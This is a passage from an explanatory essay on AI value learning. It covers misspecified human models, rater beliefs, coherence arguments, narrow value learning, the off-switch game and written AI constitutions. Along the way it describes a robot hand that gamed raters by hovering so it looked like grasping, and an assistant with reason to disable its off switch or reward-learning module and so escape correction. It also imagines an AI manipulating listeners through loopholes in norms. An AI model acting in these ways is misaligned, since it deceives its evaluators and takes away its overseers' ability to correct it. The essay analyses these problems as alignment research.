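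Rewards and penalties that cancel out also explain the result about discount factors. With a factor of 0.99, a reward one step away counts for 99% of its value now. Consider a reward function that gives 990 for entering a room and −1,000 for leaving it one step later. On entry the penalty is worth −990, so the two cancel, and an AI that assumes a factor of 0.99 can't tell whether the person's reward function contains them. But if the person's factor is 0.98, the penalty is worth only −980 on entry, and each visit has a net value of 10. Larger rewards and penalties would produce a larger net value, however close the two factors are. Skalse and Abate prove that with any error in the discount factor, the inferred reward function can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 away from the person's, and 0.5 is the distance between nearly unrelated reward functions. The same is true of any error about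 how actions change the world.

Other errors are harmless. If a person is more or less random than the AI assumes, the AI infers a reward function that is too large or too small but still ranks policies correctly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds how much reward such a person loses, measured by the AI's standard of noisy choice. The bound grows with the square of the mismatch, so a 10% mismatch contributes a factor of only 0.01. But the paper assumes that some nearby reward function explains the person's behavior exactly, which excludes many systematic biases.

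The best formal support for optimism comes from Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They first show that when actions are continuous, a tiny bias placed at exactly the actions in the dataset can produce an enormous error in the inferred reward. They consider such biases contrived, and prove that under two conditions the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/c times the average error in the mistake model. The first condition is that the data single out one reward function. The second is strong log-concavity, whose strength is measured by c. Roughly, log-concavity means that as a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive can't become attractive again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues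 also give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails.

Under these conditions, a small error in the discount factor causes at most a proportionally small error in the reward. This differs from Skalse and Abate's result because the two papers make different assumptions about what people might want. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including those with huge rewards that cancel out. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward function, and in their experiments the unknown was one number, such as the position of a landing pad in a lunar lander game. They recorded ten people playing that game, trained a policy to imitate them, and moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play toward that policy. The error in the inferred position fell as the model improved.

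Skalse and Abate object that real data rarely single out one reward function, and that two reward functions can have opposite rankings even when the squared distance between their parameters is tiny. They acknowledge that restricting the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, provided the set still contains the true one. Researchers can easily write down such a set for a landing pad, but doing so for everything Anna cares about would take much of the knowledge that value learning was supposed to supply.

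### Modeling what evaluators believe

Developers now train many AI systems on people's ratings of the systems' behavior, and raters make mistakes too. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover in front of it, because people rewarded it for what looked like grasping on video. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting a rating as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened.

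In Lang and Forré's theory, a person values an outcome by adding up its features, each multiplied by how much they like it. A rating is the same sum, but over the features that the person believes are present. Suppose there are two features, grasping and hovering, and the camera is in front of the hand. The rater believes they see grasping in every video, so we can infer from the ratings how much they value grasping, but not how much they value hovering. A side view that lets them recognize hovering would provide the missing information. Lang and Forré prove that, in general, the ratings determine the rater's values except for differences that would leave every rating unchanged. No such differences remain if the features of every possible outcome are weighted sums of the features that the rater believes are present across all observations.

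This result requires the AI to know the features and the rater's beliefs about each observation. A further theorem allows an inexact belief model, as long as it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but they have not tested this. The theory also assumes that people rate correctly given what they believe, so all their mistakes are false beliefs. This mistake model would therefore fit the robot's raters better than it fits Anna at six in the morning.

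### Could an approximate model be good enough?

Shah allowed for this in his exchange with Dai, and in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* he extends the same hope to any mistake model that is "not too misspecified". There is some experimental support for this in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021). According to Skalse and Abate's summary, the paper found that wrong models of bias can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. A bias can even be informative if the AI knows about it. In one of the paper's examples, a rational person avoids a hole whatever the rewards beyond it are worth, while an optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, and so shows the AI which reward is larger.

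However, a nearly correct reward function does not guarantee nearly correct behavior. Hong and colleagues bound the error in the reward parameters but not the resulting harm, because some environments greatly amplify small differences between the learned and true rewards. They could prove nothing about the AI's performance without knowing where it would use the reward function. This hardly matters in a lunar lander game, but a far more capable AI would search for the situations in which its reward function gives the highest scores, including any in which those scores are wrong.

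Shah mentions maximizing less as one way to limit this danger. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top 1% of actions in some distribution instead of always taking the best one, so it is less likely to choose the rare action that exploits an error. It also gives up some of the benefit of a very capable optimizer, and it doesn't need a utility function that is safe to maximize. The "good enough" reply is therefore strongest for systems less ambitious than the ones Shah set out to examine.

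### Would a capable learner correct the model?

A commenter on Steinhardt's essay argued that misspecification is a problem only for weak learners. On this view, an AI able to learn human values could also do science, and a scientist who saw that the data followed a curve would stop fitting straight lines. The AI would likewise try other models until it found one that appeared to be well-specified.

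This is a good reply if the goal is prediction. The near-optimal model of Alice makes visible errors, and a capable AI could notice them and discover hyperbolic discounting without anyone's help. But looking for errors can't rule out the theorem's degenerate pairs of planner and reward, because those pairs predict her behavior perfectly.

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, who has smoked for years and would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behavior in a wide range of imagined situations, but it doesn't follow that an assistant should offer him cigarettes.

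A stronger version of the reply is that the AI could also learn what people regard as a mistake by reading what they have written about addiction, regret and bias. It probably could, since predicting which actions people call mistakes is an ordinary prediction problem. But the AI could predict these judgments accurately without treating them as correct. Treating them as correct is a normative assumption, so someone has to build it in.

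Designers have to build fewer assumptions about human mistakes into a more capable AI. Steinhardt and Evans mention the idea that people's choices tend to reflect their values better when they have taken time to think, consulted experts or tried out the options. An AI that started with this assumption could work out many biases by comparing hasty choices with considered ones. It would still misjudge the values of anyone whose careful decisions are worse than their quick ones.

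## The turn to narrow value learning and how researchers received it

Everything so far rests on Shah's stipulation that the AI maximizes a utility function. Part two of the sequence questions this assumption because, according to the contents page, *Value Learning*, learning the right function is so difficult that it is worth asking again why an AI needs one.

The usual argument for ambitious value learning was that mathematics requires it. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. It will pay a penny for each swap to a fruit it prefers and end up with the fruit it started with. A superintelligent AI would find and fix any such flaw that people could spot, so it would look to us as if it maximized expected utility. Its designers could then influence only which utility function it maximizes, and they would have to get that function right. Shah entered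 the field thinking that getting it right was the main problem.

### Any behavior maximizes some utility function

Shah objects that every policy is optimal for some utility function. Let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, and no other policy can do better. If some actions end the agent's run early, another policy could score more by lasting longer, unless U stays at 0 after the first departure from the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann used the same construction in the degenerate pair that rewards a person for whatever they do.

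Shah's example is a robot whose motors are wired to a random number generator. It twitches and perfectly maximizes a function of this kind, but it doesn't gather resources or resist shutdown. If it breaks down, we can choose a U that rewards breaking down at that moment. Trading in a circle also doesn't have to be a mistake for an agent that cares about whole histories. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) gives the example of someone who pays to travel to Paris and then pays to come home.

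Any behavior can be described as maximizing some utility function, so that description doesn't help predict what an agent will do. Shah thinks the danger comes from goal-directed behavior, which he defines only informally as behavior that looks as if it is aimed at some outcome. An agent with almost any ambitious goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and Shah accepts that an AI built around a simple, explicit utility function would probably be such an agent. He denies only that the theorems show advanced AI must be like that.

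The strongest reply is Ronny Fernandez's, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. We can write down the twitching robot's utility function only if we already know how it will twitch, so the function doesn't help us predict its behavior. But "win at chess" is a very short description that predicts a great deal about a chess program. Fernandez therefore calls behavior goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models a utility maximizer. The robot's behavior doesn't qualify, because a program that just prints "twitch" repeatedly is shorter. Fernandez expects a maximizer to be the best model of most systems smarter than we are.

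Shah answered that this proves too much, because many people's best model of their laptop is that it wants something, and laptops are not about to take over the world. That objection works against a looser version of the definition, which depends on what the observer finds convenient, but not against the version about the shortest program. His better answer is that Fernandez explains when a utility function is informative, but the coherence theorems do not show that advanced AI will meet that condition. To expect that it will is to make a separate claim about the systems people are likely to build.

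Grace objects that Shah argues about what is possible, when we need to know what is likely. Suppose an assistant buys you a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. You now pay $6 for what used to cost $5. Some utility function ranks this sequence first, but if the assistant prefers you to have more money, it has a reason to change. Grace argues that such repairs usually make a system waste less and pursue its existing aims more effectively, and rarely turn it into something that twitches. Grace does not know how strong the pressure to make these repairs is, and points out that humans are still incoherent.

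A later commenter similarly argued that reinforcement learning that grades outcomes will penalize an AI for running in circles, so it will not produce an AI that prefers circular trades. Another replied that this is a good argument and that it supplies the extra premise Shah said was missing. That premise is about how people train AI and does not follow from coherence alone.

### Will people build goal-directed systems anyway?

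Shah thought people would build goal-directed AI by default. People have goals and want machines that help achieve them. Searching for whatever achieves a goal can turn up solutions that no person would have considered, such as move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo. Shah's best guess was that AI would come to exceed human performance through reinforcement learning, which is in theory a method for building agents that maximize reward.

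Shah did not find these reasons conclusive. The person and the AI together need to pursue the goal, but the AI by itself may not need to. For example, someone could choose a task every morning and have the AI plan only as far as the evening, although he did not claim this would be safe. He also doubted that the reinforcement learning of the time could train an AI to run a company, because the AI would have to learn from many complete careers as a chief executive.

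If an AI system's goals come from its designers' choices and not from mathematics, researchers could look for equally useful systems without goals.

About a year later, Shah said he still considered the coherence argument sound, but he now gave deep reinforcement learning a better chance of leading to general AI, which made goal-directed systems more likely. He also said he certainly no longer believed, if he ever had, that the best way to align AI was to avoid goal-directedness altogether.

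### Two definitions of narrow value learning

Part three turns to methods that do not need a complete utility function. Shah defines narrow value learning by how the system behaves in its limited domain, and does not expect it to handle situations unlike those it learned from. A program that learns what Anna likes for breakfast is an example, whether it represents her tastes explicitly or just copies what she usually makes.

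Christiano defines narrow value learning as learning people's subgoals and instrumental values, the things they want for the sake of something else. An assistant might learn that Anna wants her running shoes by the door, a quiet route and the final say over her alarm. It could help with all of these without deciding whether she values running for its own sake.

A reader pointed out that pure imitation counts as narrow value learning for Shah but apparently not for Christiano. Shah replied that the two definitions were different ways of describing the same thing, and that a good enough imitator would have to learn instrumental goals anyway.

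Narrow methods can exceed human performance, because people can often judge results that they could not produce. Anna may recognize a good training plan without being able to write one. But Shah's definition sets no sharp limit on how general a narrow system can be. A system that learns her life goals and helps her achieve them is much more general than one that learns what she likes for breakfast, and a system that behaves well in every possible situation would have achieved the goal of ambitious value learning. The turn to narrow methods therefore postpones some of the original difficulty, and developers must know where a system's domain ends.

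### Feedback and reward uncertainty

Shah compares ambitious value learning to programming a car to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. The programmer would have to predict every gust of wind and the movements of every other car. With sensors, the car only has to detect and correct errors. An AI that acts for decades will also encounter technologies and choices that nobody foresaw, so Shah wants it to keep learning from people what they want.

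The simplest design keeps an estimate of the reward function, acts to maximize it, and updates it after feedback. This gives the AI a perverse incentive to disable the part that learns, because by its current estimate, any future change to the estimate will make it act worse.

A better design makes the AI uncertain about the reward and lets it plan for what it will learn. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this idea in the off-switch game. Suppose an assistant is considering entering Anna in a marathon. It thinks there is a 90% chance that this is worth 10 to her and a 10% chance that it is worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 8. If it asks first and Anna always answers correctly, she stops it in the bad case and the expected value rises to 9. The assistant therefore has a reason to let her stop it. But if Anna gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, the expected value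 of asking is only 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 7, and the assistant does better by not asking.

Even if Anna is perfectly rational, the incentive lasts only while the assistant has something to learn. Once it is certain that the marathon is worth 10, it gains nothing by asking. Shah expects that a realistic AI might disable its off switch, gather evidence until it had learned all it could, and then maximize the reward function it had inferred. If the true reward function was never among the candidates, the inferred one would be wrong and Anna could no longer correct it. Uncertainty therefore does not solve the problem with ambitious value learning, since an AI with all the evidence would again maximize a single function.

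Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behavior leaves some uncertainty about the reward function that no evidence can remove. This uncertainty doesn't help either, because if the probabilities of the candidate functions never change, maximizing expected reward is the same as maximizing their weighted average, which is also a single function.

One commenter argued that an AI should be more cautious because people have already shaped the world to suit themselves. It should assume that any state far from the familiar ones is probably bad and possibly catastrophic. Shah liked the idea, which had motivated his own work on inferring preferences from the state of the world. But he said that it describes how an agent should reason, and his main concern was how to make a neural network reason that way.

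### Learning what not to do

The most modest proposal in the sequence is to learn norms. Shah argues that if people can keep improving AI, it is enough for now that AI does not ruin that process, so it mainly has to learn what not to do. For example, an AI could infer from an unbroken vase in a busy room that people avoid knocking it over. Children learn a society's norms fairly reliably, whereas nobody has written down a complete account of a person's values. People would stay in charge and use norm-following systems to make better decisions and technology.

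Norms developed among people of roughly equal abilities, so they may not work for a much more capable AI. One commenter imagined a society that lets everyone say what they like and encourages them to be interesting. This is harmless among humans, but an AI with superhuman skill might find words that control the listener without breaking any rule. Shah thought that a capable AI would very likely find such loopholes in a fixed list of norms, and that norms would have to change as fast as the world does.

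### Researchers who kept the ambitious aim

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for combining a person's preferences into a utility function, and he explained it on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. His method starts from the judgments people make when they imagine alternatives and uses their views about their own preferences to settle conflicts. Armstrong thus supplies by hand the normative assumptions that his theorem with Mindermann shows are necessary. He aims for an adequate result and does not claim it would be philosophically ideal.

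Armstrong later criticized Shah's alternative, a well-motivated AI that asks people what they prefer. Such an AI would need to know when to ask and how to phrase its questions without steering the answers. For example, "Shall I move six centimeters to the right?" is usually an annoying question, but it matters if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. Armstrong thinks both tasks require much of the knowledge of human values that asking was supposed to replace. A commenter objected that a well-meaning person could help even an alien, by first learning how it thinks and being very careful until then. Armstrong doubted this would work if the alien were strange enough. They disagree partly about whether good intentions and general intelligence are enough to learn someone's values, which the theorem does not settle.

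Alignment researcher Charlie Steiner also continued to work on value learning, but in his sequence *Reducing Goodhart* he gave up the idea that there is one true set of human values to find. He held that we can reasonably model a person's values in many ways, and that an AI should be judged by how it handles the differences among those models.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, agreed with Shah's point about coherence but not with the direction he took from it. She argued that protecting the world from someone else's unaligned AI may require long, sophisticated plans, and that making such plans is almost by definition goal-directed. She also doubted that people could do much of the planning themselves while their AI remained competitive with fully autonomous ones. Shah had used the same economic pressure to argue against settling for imitation, and Kosoy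 applied it to the alternatives he proposed.

### Researchers who wanted something else

Other researchers argued that a utility function was the wrong form for human values. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), Kaj Sotala had argued that the standard concept of preference is inadequate, and that values are mental representations whose emotional pull depends on context. On this account, running attracts Anna in the evening and repels her at six in the morning, and there may be no fixed utility behind the two reactions. Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), which appeared while Shah's sequence was being published, instead applies impossibility theorems from ethics to AI systems that pursue several objectives at once, when none of the objectives can be reduced to another.

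*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the assumption is still widespread. Inverse reinforcement learning and the common methods of training language models on people's choices between answers both depend on it. The paper proposes aligning AI with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general assistant. This avoids having to find a person's true utility function, but it requires people to agree on the standards.

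A third group would have AI follow instructions or accept correction, and leave the harder problem of human values for later, hoping that obedient AI could eventually help people solve it. Seth Herd's *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), one of the later posts that link back to *What is ambitious value learning?*, takes this approach.

That plan depends on the people giving the instructions, so it needs protections for their judgment as well as obedient machines. In the discussion of *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, the last post of part two, a commenter worried that real humans "could be corrupted" before an AI could work out what wiser versions of them would want. The only remedy he saw was an AI with the fixed goal of deferring to those idealized humans. Another participant agreed that such an AI could solve the problem and that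 it was unclear whether an AI without goals could.

### Language models and the old worry

Language models learn about human values from an enormous amount of writing, which gave researchers a new reason to reopen the question. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, who studies the future of AI, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people can. Earlier writers had treated producing a function that does this as a major difficulty, and Barnett thought they should now be more optimistic.

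Eliezer Yudkowsky and others associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that they had always expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it act on them. Barnett had anticipated this answer. He said he was talking about judgments that people can obtain and use, for instance to train or check another system, rather than knowledge hidden inside an AI that might ignore it.

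Both sides have a point, because they are discussing different parts of the problem. If Anna describes her mornings to a language model, it can give a sensible opinion about whether she is making a mistake, which inverse reinforcement learning could not do from her use of an alarm clock. But the model's judgments may become unreliable when a far more capable system searches for whatever the model will score most highly. Barnett's evidence is strong for using a language model to judge ordinary situations, and much weaker for using its judgments as the target of such a search, as ambitious value learning requires.

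Developers now train language models first by imitation and then on people's judgments, two techniques that Shah listed under narrow value learning. Training still uses reward functions, but developers don't present them as a record of everything people care about.

Developers also describe the conduct they want in words. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) explains how Anthropic's Claude models should act and why, and asks them to put safety first in most conflicts. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organizes its guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. At both companies, people wrote the normative assumptions down rather than inferring a utility function from human behavior, and a model has to interpret them in cases the writers did not foresee.

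Shah's research went in a similar direction. The introduction to his later talk describes him as working on ways to specify good behavior other than reward functions. But written principles can go out of date, as Shah feared fixed norms would. Gillian Hadfield (2025) argues in *Alignment is social* that static documents such as constitutions are insufficient because societies keep revising their shared judgments about how to behave. She wants AI systems that can follow those judgments as they change.
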